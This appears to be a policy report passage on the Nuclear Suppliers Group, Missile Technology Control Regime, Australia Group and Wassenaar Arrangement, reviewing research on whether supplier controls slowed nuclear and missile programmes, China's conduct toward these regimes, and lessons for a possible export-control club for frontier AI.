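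The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) allowed exports to Indian civil facilities under IAEA inspection. In return, India had promised to separate its civil and military sites, follow the group's guidelines, continue its moratorium on testing and withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it. India adhered to the rules unilaterally and was rewarded with access to exports but not a vote, although the group's chair consults it about changes to the rules.

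Supporters could fairly argue that more of India's nuclear industry would now be open to inspection. Critics worried about what would happen if India broke its word. New Zealand declared that a nuclear test would void the exemption, but the text provides only that members will meet and consult. The consensus rule, which had made the exemption hard to grant in 2008, means that a single member could then block a decision to cut India off.

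A club for frontier AI would face similar requests. Its leading member will want to supply a partner for reasons unrelated to safety, and the other members will have to decide whether the rule is worth a quarrel. The Nuclear Suppliers Group survived its own quarrel. According to its *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), it agreed changes to its lists in 2023, 2024 and 2025, even though both Russia and the Western states took part.

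### Missiles, drones and a threshold from 1987

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987. Several developing countries were working on ballistic missiles, and the founders wanted to keep them from acquiring the means to deliver a nuclear weapon.

The main rule of the Missile Technology Control Regime puts any rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres in Category I, the more sensitive of the control list's two categories. The founders took 500 kilograms as the weight of a simple nuclear warhead and 300 kilometres as the distance that would matter in a regional war. Governments review Category I exports under a "strong presumption of denial". Category II covers less capable systems and many components, and governments judge those exports case by case.

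In 1987 a large unmanned aircraft was, for practical purposes, a cruise missile. Manufacturers later developed reusable drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, which is flown remotely, drops its weapons and returns to base. The Reaper exceeds both of the regime's thresholds, so the regime treats it like a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. American manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to countries outside the regime.

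The United States proposed a change to its partners in March 2018 but did not win consensus. In July 2020 it acted alone and began to treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in Category II, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* reports that the Biden administration kept the policy. On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review drone exports as it reviews those of manned fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reports that this opened the way for a sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia.

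The American argument has some merit, because range and payload are a poor way to tell a surveillance aircraft from a missile. The method is more worrying, because the consensus rule protects the wording of the guidelines but not their interpretation, and any other member can now cite the American example to justify a contentious sale. Russia is also a member and, according to Murphy (2021), took the chair at a meeting in Sochi in October 2021, four months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and was due to hold it until the next year's meeting.

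Thresholds for AI, such as the 10^26 operations in the American control on model weights, would probably become outdated faster, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. A club that wrote such a number into its rules would need a quick way to change it, or its members would start interpreting it as they pleased.

### The Australia Group and the no-undercut rule

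Iraq made the chemical weapons it used in its war with Iran in the 1980s partly from chemicals bought openly from Western companies. Several governments responded with export controls, but their lists of controlled chemicals differed, so a buyer could turn to a country that had not listed the chemical it wanted. Australia invited fifteen states and the European Commission to a meeting in Brussels in June 1985 to align the lists.

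The Australia Group controls precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, along with certain biological agents and production equipment. Most precursors have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol is used to make inks and dyes as well as mustard gas, and sodium fluoride, a toothpaste ingredient, can help make sarin. The members therefore cannot ban the trade and have to judge the buyer.

Suppose one member refuses to sell a precursor to a trading company because it suspects a weapons programme, and notifies the other members. Under the no-undercut rule, if the company then asks a second member for essentially the same product, that government must consult the first before approving the sale. The second government therefore knows about the refusal when it decides, and the buyer cannot simply ask one member after another until one agrees.

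The rule depends on members telling one another whom they have refused, which can reveal what their intelligence services know. Sharing this information is easier in the Australia Group than elsewhere, because most of its members are allies and neither Russia nor China belongs. But the rule has no effect when the first government sees no reason to refuse. In January 2012, when Syria was already in civil conflict, Britain licensed exports of sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride to a Syrian buyer, supposedly for finishing metal window frames. It revoked the licences that summer after new EU sanctions, before any of the chemicals had left.

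The group also had to justify its existence after the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty open to all states, took effect in 1997. Some developing countries argued that parties to the convention should not face extra restrictions from a private club. The members kept their controls, and India, once among the critics, joined in 2018. Forty-two countries and the EU attended the group's June 2026 meeting in Paris (Australia Group, 2026).

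### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers the widest range of goods and requires the least of its members. They agree on two lists, one for arms and one for dual-use goods, and then each decides alone what to license. They report certain arms deliveries and refusals to one another. If a member approves a sale of a sensitive dual-use item that another member refused in the previous three years, it has to tell the rest within sixty days after the approval. The government that refused therefore learns it has been undercut only after the sale has been approved.

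This concession made it possible to include Russia and other former targets of COCOM, which would hardly have given Western governments a say over their arms sales. The arrangement's main product is the dual-use list. The European Union and many other governments copy it into their own law, so a change agreed in Vienna can bind exporters across much of the world. Because of this, a drafting error in the list became an international problem.

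### The attempt to control intrusion software

In the early 2010s researchers and journalists found that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. Gamma, an Anglo-German firm, made FinFisher, and the Italian company Hacking Team made a competing product. Britain proposed that Wassenaar members control such tools, and they agreed in December 2013.

They defined "intrusion software" as software that is built to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts or alters data, or changes a program's normal running so that it carries out outside instructions. They controlled the systems and software for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the intrusion software itself, so victims do not break the law by crossing a border with an infected phone.

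The last of these, technology for developing intrusion software, caused the trouble. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw, to prove that the flaw is real. The researcher then explains the exploit to the company that must fix the program, which may well be abroad. The exploit fits the definition of intrusion software, and the explanation is technology for developing it. The definition described what code does, and attackers and defenders write code that does much the same things.

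EU countries applied the control from the end of 2014. In the United States, BIS proposed its own version in May 2015. It would have required licences for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of denial for tools that exploited previously unknown flaws. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, some just to discuss flaws with its own staff in other countries. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year, citing the legal complications. In December, 125 members of Congress asked the White House to rethink the plan.

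BIS shelved its proposal, and in 2016 the United States went back to Vienna to renegotiate. Its delegation included outside specialists such as Katie Moussouris, who had built programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws. The other members accepted only minor changes that year. In December 2017 they exempted the exchange of technology for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", meaning work with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. They also narrowed the control on software to tools that command, control, create or deliver intrusion software, and exempted ordinary software updates. The United States applied the revised control in March 2022, more than eight years after the first vote.

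The control probably achieved little against spyware in those years. A listing requires a company to apply for a licence, which governments can grant. Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence covering many countries and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked company files exposed its customers.

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities work the way security researchers do. They write prompts that defeat a model's safeguards and share them with the developer, and a malicious user could use the same prompts. A control list that described those prompts by their effect would catch the testers first. Security researchers also protested after the members had adopted the text, and correcting it took four years, even though the members could still work together and the United States was pushing for the change.

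### The exemption for the public domain

The Wassenaar lists do not apply to technology or software "in the public domain", which the members define as available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright alone does not take something out of the public domain. Basic scientific research is also exempt. These exemptions exist because governments objected in principle to licensing scientific publishing, and because a licence is pointless for something that anyone can already download.

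For intrusion software, the exemption had a perverse effect. A researcher might need a licence to report a flaw privately to a foreign company, but did not need one to post the exploit on the internet, where anyone, including criminals, could get it.

Open-weight models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. If states added model weights to the Wassenaar list under the existing exemption, a developer would need a licence to send its weights to one trusted laboratory abroad but not to release them to the whole world. The American control of January 2025 worked this way, since it covered only closed models. Some open-weight licences restrict who may redistribute the model, and lawyers could dispute whether those models count as public. But to control the release of weights, a club would have to drop the exemption for them and so regulate publication, which supplier regimes have always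 avoided.

### The consensus rule since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine put two members of the Wassenaar Arrangement at war with each other, and much of the arrangement's work concerns arms and their components. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia has vetoed several additions to the control list. The pandemic also contributed to the slow pace, because the members held no full annual meeting in 2020 or 2021.

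Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can still clarify and shorten its control list, so calling it paralysed, as people often do, goes a little too far. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members clarified the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. But members can't add a new technology if Russia objects, and new technologies are the ones that matter for AI.

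Other members have bypassed the veto. A growing number of states, and then the EU, have adopted controls on items that experts had already discussed in Vienna, including certain chips and chip-making equipment. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites the Financial Times as reporting that the EU's move was the first time since the invasion that the European Commission had acted without international consensus. The Commission argued that a single European list would be more effective and fairer to companies than separate national lists.

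The arrangement still has some use as a place for experts to draft text, even when it cannot adopt what they write. The workaround suits governments that already agree with one another, but it leaves Russia free to sell the items and gives up the common list that was the main reason for having the arrangement. The other members cannot easily remove Russia, because under the consensus rule Russia could block that decision too.

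## What studies find about the effect of supplier controls

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as twenty-five new states might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. The US Defense Department predicted eight. Knox and Squassoni (2021) count nine nuclear-armed countries today. The nuclear suppliers' group does not explain why Kennedy's forecast failed, because only China and Israel acquired nuclear weapons in the decade after his warning, and the suppliers did not meet in London until 1975.

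Researchers have tried to separate the effect of supply from other limits on states' nuclear programmes. Some compare states that received nuclear help with states that did not, and others trace how particular programmes got their equipment.

### Which kinds of nuclear help matter

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) tested whether "sensitive" assistance makes a state more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He counted help as sensitive if it went into designing or building a weapon, supplied a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or contributed to a plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. He did not count reactors, training or missiles. He found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000. Nine states acquired the bomb in those years, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help.

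Kroenig's data cover 156 countries, with one entry per country per year and 5,901 entries in total. He used a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the chance that a state without the bomb gets it in a given year. After adjusting for wealth, industry, rivals, allies, type of government and trade, sensitive assistance multiplied that chance by about eight. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error compatible with anything from about 2 to 28. Among the 18 states that had a weapons programme, the multiple was about four.

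A state's own industry mattered even more. A state that made steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had a chance about thirty times as high. This is a problem for supplier regimes because they can't withhold a country's own industry.

The result also depends on very few countries. It remains statistically significant if any one of China, Israel and Pakistan is left out, but not if any two are. Kroenig thought this unsurprising, since only one successful recipient then remains.

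Kroenig's list of recipients also shows who was selling, and when:

| First sensitive help | Recipients | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1975 | China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan | Soviet Union to China, France to the rest; China later also helped Pakistan |
| 1976–1980 | Iraq, Brazil, Egypt | Italy, West Germany, France |
| 1984–1997 | Iran, Algeria, Libya, North Korea | China, Pakistan |

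European governments kept selling for a few years after the London group promised "restraint" in 1975. From 1984, every new recipient on the list got its help from China, which did not join the group until 2004, or from Pakistan, which has never joined. We would expect this if the regime eventually restrained its members and buyers then went elsewhere, though a dozen cases can't prove it. Kroenig's later book, *Exporting the Bomb*, argues that states supply such help mainly to constrain an enemy rather than to earn money. If so, a regime that only removes the commercial incentive to sell will not prevent the most dangerous sales.

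In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that governments signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start and to complete a weapons programme, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or providing a reactor.

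Kroenig had tested something very similar in a footnote and found the opposite. Countries that had received foreign help with a reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire the bomb. He suggested that they might be honoring the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers peaceful technology to states that give up weapons. He and three others replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

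Fuhrmann and Kroenig disagree partly because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements and looked at whether countries started weapons programmes as well as whether those programmes succeeded. Kroenig looked at whether a country had ever had help with a reactor and later acquired a weapon. Governments already interested in the bomb may also sign more agreements, in which case the agreements would predict weapons programmes without causing them.

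Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries running or building nuclear power stations were not significantly more likely than other countries to seek nuclear weapons, and that those that did seek them were not significantly more likely to succeed. Because so few states have nuclear weapons, such a test could easily miss a real effect. But Miller also suggests why the effect might be small. A country with a power programme buys regularly from foreign firms and is usually subject to inspections, so outsiders are more likely to notice a weapons project. It also has more to lose from sanctions.

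Miller attributes these restraints largely to governments that feared civilian programmes would lead to weapons. Supplying a good under conditions may therefore restrain a buyer better than refusing it, at least for reactors. The case for refusal is much stronger for enrichment and reprocessing plants. Advanced AI chips are hard to place in either group because the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

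### Centrifuges that states built themselves

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at roughly the speed of sound to separate the lighter uranium needed for a bomb from the heavier kind. Since the 1970s, states that want nuclear weapons have preferred this technology because its plants are small, cheap to run and easy to hide.

Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help and without materials that export controls could block. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp examined 21 programmes and found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

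In a companion chapter in Sokolski's edited volume *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), Kemp reports that programmes without foreign assistance took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to get a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. The early American and British teams had at most 15 technical staff and needed about 15 months. Australia's team never had more than six people and took almost six years.

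Kemp then estimates that about 5,000 basic centrifuges can produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one simple implosion bomb. A workshop of 15 to 30 people making 20 machines a day could build them in about a year. The centrifuges would cost less than $10 million at the price a German company asked for a similar machine in 1959, adjusted for inflation. Export controls cover finished rotor tubes and the special electrical drives, but a state can shape its own tubes from uncontrolled material, and the British ran their first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers.

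The basic centrifuge design came from the Soviet Union, where captured German and Austrian scientists worked on it after the Second World War. One of them, Gernot Zippe, rebuilt the machine in the United States, and the American government released his reports to the public between 1958 and 1960. Staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended secrecy in 1960 but recognised that it could only slow the spread of the latest advances, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk*. Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil started centrifuge programmes over the next two decades, most of them working from Zippe's reports.

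*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation, takes the opposing view that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit purchases abroad. Kemp replies that Pakistan and Iran had their own programmes before they got foreign help and would almost certainly have succeeded without it, though the second claim is a judgement about something that did not happen. The countries that built centrifuges independently include Sweden, Italy and Australia, whose engineers could draw on far more industry than Libya's could, so they are an uncertain guide to what a poorer country could do under pressure.

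Kemp's result also applies to only one technology. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Acton describes a US programme to enrich uranium with lasers that the company in charge abandoned after 27 years and more than $2 billion in spending. Kemp thinks export controls still help against high-performance centrifuges and routes to the bomb that do not use centrifuges.

Most countries that mastered the centrifuge never built a bomb. Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that they seem content with the option, and that they value good economic and security ties more than an arsenal. Supplier controls can hardly explain the restraint of countries that already had the technology.

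### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a contractor on the Dutch centrifuge programme. In 1975 he stole designs and supplier lists and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. European and Canadian engineers helped him, although their countries were joining the suppliers' group or already belonged to it.

Khan later became a supplier himself, selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea and offering it to Iraq and Syria. Libya also got a weapon design. The Washington Institute notes that Pakistan's former ruler Pervez Musharraf accused Khan of sending centrifuges to North Korea in the late 1990s, after North Korean technicians had helped Pakistan build a missile. Kroenig counts the transfers by Khan's network as state assistance because Pakistani heads of state and army chiefs actively supported them, although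 people often describe the network as a private black market.

The network could bypass the regime because it spread the work across countries with weak or no export controls. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and trading companies in Dubai forwarded them. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities intercepted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying Malaysian parts to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

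Khan's customers may have got less than they paid for. In Kemp's account, Khan sold incomplete drawings of an advanced and difficult machine, which probably slowed Pakistan's own programme and misled later buyers. German engineers who worked separately with Iraq and South Africa gave much better help. Kroenig records all three of Khan's foreign customers as states that received sensitive help without acquiring a weapon, but his data end in 2000, and one of the three, North Korea, tested its first device in 2006.

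Buying from Khan also exposed his customers to intelligence services that were watching him. A US commission found that a "disproportionately large volume" of American intelligence about Libya's programme concerned its purchases. The programmes of states that built centrifuges by themselves stayed hidden for much longer. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it 34 years later, when Russia disclosed it. American agencies also missed Iraq's centrifuge work until Iraq revealed it after the 1991 Gulf War. If a regime shuts down every illicit supplier, the remaining programmes may therefore go undetected.

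Counting imports can mislead analysts. According to an interview with MIT News on North Korea's nuclear programme, American intelligence relied largely on import counts because policymakers presumed the country could not organise advanced research at home.

### Missiles and the Condor II

Missiles are a somewhat better test of a supplier regime, because many programmes began before the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and then had to deal with its controls. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry compared their histories in *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003).

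The Condor II missile project did the most to make the regime's reputation. In the 1980s, Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked together on this two-stage missile, designed to carry about 500 kilograms over about 1,000 kilometres. They depended on West German and Italian companies for much of the technology. After the G7 countries founded the regime in 1987, they put pressure on these companies. In 1988, American agents arrested a rocket engineer in California who was trying to send Egypt a controlled heat-resistant material.

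Egypt withdrew soon afterwards. Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, wanted better relations with the United States and needed help with a collapsing economy. His government cancelled the Condor II missile in the early 1990s, gave up the hardware and joined the MTCR in 1993. Export controls had slowed the program and raised its cost, but Argentina stopped because its government valued American goodwill more than the missile. Iraq, which had no such relationship to protect, tried to continue until the Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

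Missile programmes in India, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea continued despite the Missile Technology Control Regime. India could draw on its own space programme and engineers. North Korea copied Soviet Scud missiles and sold the copies to Iran and Pakistan, much as Khan sold centrifuge technology. Mistry's comparison suggests that export controls delayed programmes, but that ending a programme usually also took political or economic pressure from the United States.

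Supplier controls on rocket technology held back India's satellite launcher far more than its missiles. In 1993 the United States persuaded Russia not to transfer the technology for a cryogenic rocket engine, which burns super-cooled fuel, to India's space agency. India first launched a satellite with its own cryogenic engine about two decades later, in January 2014. But such engines are poorly suited to military missiles, because crews can't keep the fuel loaded for long. India's Agni missiles use solid fuel and continued to improve throughout that period.

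### What the comparisons cannot show

Kroenig and Fuhrmann measured the help that suppliers gave, not export controls. Their results don't by themselves show that refusing help has the opposite effect, because a state that is refused may find another seller, build the technology itself, or give up. Their data don't show how often each of these happens.

Suppliers refuse the states that worry them most, so comparing refused buyers with successful ones would give a misleading estimate of what refusals achieve. Suppose suppliers refuse ten suspect states and supply ninety trusted ones. Five of the suspect states would have acquired nuclear weapons without the refusals, but only three do. One of the trusted states also acquires them. The refusals prevent two cases, but 30 percent of refused states acquire nuclear weapons, compared with about 1 percent of supplied states, so a naive comparison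 would make refusal appear to increase the risk.

Estimates of the effect of sensitive assistance are subject to a bias in the other direction. France helped Israel, and the Soviet Union helped China, partly because each wanted to strengthen a partner, and a supplier with that aim will choose a partner likely to use the help. Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching each assisted state with similar unassisted ones. In the matched sample, assisted states were about thirteen times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year. But he could match states only on characteristics in his data, such as wealth and rivals, which did not include how badly a government wanted the bomb.

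The case studies are also incomplete, because successful refusals rarely leave a record. A government that quietly drops plans for an enrichment plant because of the cost never appears on a list of weapons programmes. Kemp's chapter draws its figures from countries that succeeded in acquiring centrifuges, so it can show that modest resources are sometimes enough, but not how many governments tried and failed. The suppliers' records of refusals would help, but the regimes keep them confidential.

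It is equally hard to separate the effect of export controls from the effects of other influences acting at the same time. Kroenig found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. In most of his models, states with a nuclear-armed ally were also less likely to do so. States often join the treaty, accept inspections, rely on an ally and lose access to sensitive technology at around the same time. No statistical method can separate the effects of these changes when only nine states have acquired nuclear weapons.

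### When controls bought time

The evidence supports the claim that supplier controls have delayed some programmes, in some cases by many years. How well controls work depends partly on the technology. They work better on things that are hard to make even with the plans, such as plants whose operators learn mostly by trial and error. They work poorly once a usable design is public and ordinary workshops can make the parts.

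The controls also weaken over time. Kemp points out that the technology needed for a nuclear weapon has stayed the same while countries' industries have improved, so a barrier that held in 1960 had largely gone by the 1980s. Frontier AI, by contrast, keeps advancing, and a country without the best chips may stay behind the leaders for as long as the controls last. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, that country may still reach it later, with fewer chips and better methods.

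The other conditions are political. Every important supplier has to take part, or at least not exploit the others' restraint. Some of the studies Miller reviews argue that competition among nuclear suppliers lowers export standards. The buyer's institutions matter too. Kemp thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed mainly because they could not run a research programme well, and that shortages of foreign technology made this weakness worse.

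Most importantly, governments have to use the delay that controls create to persuade the buyer to stop. The United States stopped the nuclear weapons programmes of Taiwan and South Korea, which relied on it for their security. Libya gave up its programme in return for relief from sanctions. Governments learned early about Pakistan's purchases and obstructed some of them, but nothing they could offer or threaten mattered more to Pakistan than matching India's bomb.

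## How China has behaved inside and outside the regimes

China was Pakistan's most important supplier. According to the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* (2005), investigators of the Khan network found that China gave Pakistan the design of a 25-kiloton nuclear warhead, along with test data, in the mid-1980s. China was then a fairly new seller. A 1983 American intelligence estimate, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), traced the change to 1979, when Chinese leaders realised that they could not afford their modernisation plans and told ministries to start selling surpluses abroad. From 1981 China exported nuclear materials without international inspections, mainly to earn foreign currency.

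China has since joined one of the four supplier regimes, applied unsuccessfully to a second and held talks with the other two.

### Joining the nuclear suppliers

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of its five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In 1996 it promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors. In October 1997 it joined the Zangger Committee, which lists the exports that require inspections under the treaty.

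In return, the United States could offer to put into effect the nuclear cooperation agreement that the two governments had signed in 1985. Congress had blocked it until the President certified that China's conduct had improved, which President Clinton did in January 1998.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China on 28 May 2004. Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* describes the argument in Washington beforehand. The Bush administration supported China in public, while John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, and officials at the Defense Department opposed it in private. Congressman Henry Hyde asked whether China would obstruct the group, as Russia had when members questioned its exports. John Wolf, an assistant secretary of state, replied that he did not expect the same difficulties.

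### The Chashma reactors

The difficulties arose over reactors at Chashma, a nuclear power site in Pakistan. The group's guidelines forbid reactor sales to Pakistan because it does not open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. China agreed in 1991 to build the first reactor there, according to NTI, and announced the second about three weeks before joining the group. Other members accepted that both were "grandfathered", or exempt because the deals predated China's promises.

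The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal* reported that in 2010 the Chinese government confirmed it would build two more reactors, Chashma 3 and 4, under what it said was a 2003 contract. Several members raised the matter at the group's 2011 meeting. According to a diplomat who spoke to Dawn, China replied that the grandfathered agreement covered both reactors and that it felt no need to go further. The group's public statement did not mention Chashma. When news of another reactor deal emerged, a State Department official told The Washington Times (2013) that the United States understood China to have agreed, when it joined the group, to sell no more reactors for the site. China has built or is building five reactors there, and the United States accepts only the first two as consistent with the guidelines.

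The American version is more plausible. If a contract from 2003 covered four reactors, China should have told the group in 2004, and the members who let it join seem to have known of only two. The Carnegie Endowment (2011), which spoke to people who were there, also describes contracts for two reactors. But the group keeps its meetings confidential, so outsiders cannot check what China promised.

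China's defenders can point to the waiver that the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India in 2008. India and Pakistan are both nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, and China told the group at the time that it favoured "non-discrimination". The two cases differ in procedure. The United States asked the group for an exemption and had to win over every member, whereas China interpreted its own promise and went ahead with supplying Pakistan. Other members could only complain, because the group has no penalties.

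### India's application to join

India's waiver let it trade but gave it no vote in the group. At the group's 2016 meeting in Seoul, most members supported India's application to join, but China blocked it. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*, China's reasons were that there was no consensus and that India had not signed the NPT.

The first reason is circular, since China was one of the states withholding consensus. The second is more serious, and China has repeated it ever since. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, states that strengthening the NPT should be the "goal of and criterion for" the group's work. Admitting India would give a state outside the treaty a veto over rules meant to support it. The group has had such a member before, though,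 since France stayed outside the treaty until 1992.

China's friendship with Pakistan offers another explanation. According to NTI, analysts generally think China helps Pakistan in order to contain India. India has joined the three regimes in which China has no vote. Still, China may not be the only obstacle in the fourth, because majority support for admitting India does not rule out other objectors.

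Italy has used a veto this way too. In October 2015 it blocked India's application to the Missile Technology Control Regime. *India's Bid to Join Missile Regime Fails* (Davenport, 2015) quotes an official who thought the likely reason was a dispute over two Italian marines India had arrested after a fisherman was shot.

### Missile promises and American sanctions

The Missile Technology Control Regime's founders saw China as a country to keep missile technology away from, and China thought the regime was unfair. Huang (2012) explains in *Bridging the gap* that Chinese officials saw rich countries restricting ballistic missiles, in which developing countries had invested heavily, while still selling combat aircraft that could deliver the same weapons.

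The United States tried to make China follow the rules anyway. It imposed sanctions when it learned of missile sales, and lifted them when China promised to stop.

| Date | What the United States did | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Imposed sanctions over M-11 missiles for Pakistan and planned M-9 technology for Syria, then lifted them | Promised to respect the regime's limits |
| 1993–94 | Imposed sanctions over M-11 components for Pakistan, then lifted them | Promised to export no ground-to-ground missile above the limits |
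| November 2000 | Agreed to lift sanctions over earlier transfers and to consider letting China launch American satellites | Promised not to help any country build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and to publish a control list |
| September 2001 | Imposed new sanctions, which ended the satellite talks | |
| August 2002 | | Published missile export regulations and a control list |
| 2004 | Imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies in September, then opposed China's membership | Applied to join the regime |

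China argued that it could sell the M-11 missile because its advertised range with a 500-kilogram load was 280 kilometres, just inside the regime's limit of 300. American experts replied that the missile could reach 300 kilometres with a slightly lighter load. In October 1994 China accepted a test of "inherent capability", which is based on what a missile could do if its owner traded payload for range. This ruled out selling the M-11. The United States lifted its sanctions in exchange, according to *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal 1994).

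More reports of transfers to Pakistan followed, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concluded in 2000 that China had apparently broken its promises of both 1992 and 1994. In November 2000 China made a broader promise, declaring that it had no intention to assist "in any way" with ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It also said it would publish rules, and it did so in 2002. The rules include a catch-all clause, and their list is almost identical to the regime's.

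Bondaz, Liu and Maitre (2021) compiled China's known, reported and rumoured missile transfers from the 1980s to 2020 in *The Hague Code of Conduct and China*. They found that China rarely exported complete ballistic missiles, and did so mostly before 1994. Later sales mostly stayed within the regime's formal limits. In 2017, for example, Qatar displayed a Chinese missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, both just under the limits. China marketed another model, the M-20, with the same range and payload. China is not known to have exported the M-9, which has a range of 600 kilometres.

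Pakistan was again the exception. Reports described Chinese help with a missile factory there and, in 2000, twelve shipments of components for its Shaheen missiles, one model of which can fly about 2,500 kilometres. Bondaz and colleagues judge that China is willing to break the rules covertly when they would stop it supplying such a close partner.

### The application that went nowhere

In September 2003 China's foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, wrote to the missile regime that China was ready to consider joining. Experts from both sides met in Paris in February 2004 and in Beijing that June to compare control lists and enforcement. China applied to join the same year.

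The regime's members met in Seoul that October and could not agree to admit China. "They're not there yet," an American official said in Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*. At the next annual meeting, in Madrid, members decided not to discuss the application. Russia and Britain were more willing than the United States to acknowledge progress, but according to the Arms Control Association, all the members agreed that China still had to do much more to stop sensitive exports. More than twenty years later, NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still lists the application as under review.

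China is not formally a unilateral adherent either. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* says that a state gets that status by notifying the regime and committing to both its current rules and future changes to them. Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia have done this. China made its promises mainly to the United States, and Bondaz and colleagues describe them as tied to the original 1987 guidelines.

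### Why China thinks it was refused

Chinese officials and scholars blame politics for China's exclusion from the missile regime. Officials told Huang they found it ironic that China had rewritten its rules and offered to join, but got nothing in return. Ren Yuanzhe of China Foreign Affairs University wrote in 2012 that the regime mainly serves Western countries, "especially the United States". The government's published statements are milder. *China's Export Controls* (2021), from the State Council Information Office, lists five rounds of talks with the regime and calls for export control groups to be just, open and more representative. The 2025 white paper mentions only "contacts" with the regime and leaves out China's application.

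Politics affects admission. Italy's veto shows that a member can refuse an applicant for reasons unrelated to missiles. Zaborsky, who wanted China admitted, argued that bargaining over politics and trade had replaced the original entry standards, and that the regime had let in countries that did not even export missile technology. Ten other applicants also failed in 2004, including Slovenia, which posed little missile threat. Their failure supports China's case that a good record was not enough to get in, but it also makes it harder to argue that the members singled China out.

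The members had solid reasons for doubt too. American intelligence officials alleged that Chinese firms were supplying missile technology to Iran during the membership talks. China has also stayed out of the Hague Code of Conduct, a missile agreement it would have been welcome to join, so a complaint about exclusive clubs can't explain its absence. The code was adopted in 2002 and had 143 participants in 2021. It is voluntary and doesn't restrict trade. Participants are expected to announce missile and space launches in advance and to show restraint in building ballistic missiles. China voted for the UN resolutions supporting the code in 2004, 2005 and 2008, but abstained on every one from 2010 to 2020. Bondaz and colleagues attribute this to secrecy about China's own arsenal and to a fear that the code could turn into a form of trade control.

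### Chemicals, germs and dual-use goods

China has copied much of the Australia Group's work without joining. In October 2002 it published its first export rules for biological materials, with a control list identical to the group's. That month it also published a chemical list that covered the equipment the group controls and added 20 possible ingredients of chemical weapons. By 2021 it had held six rounds of consultations with the group.

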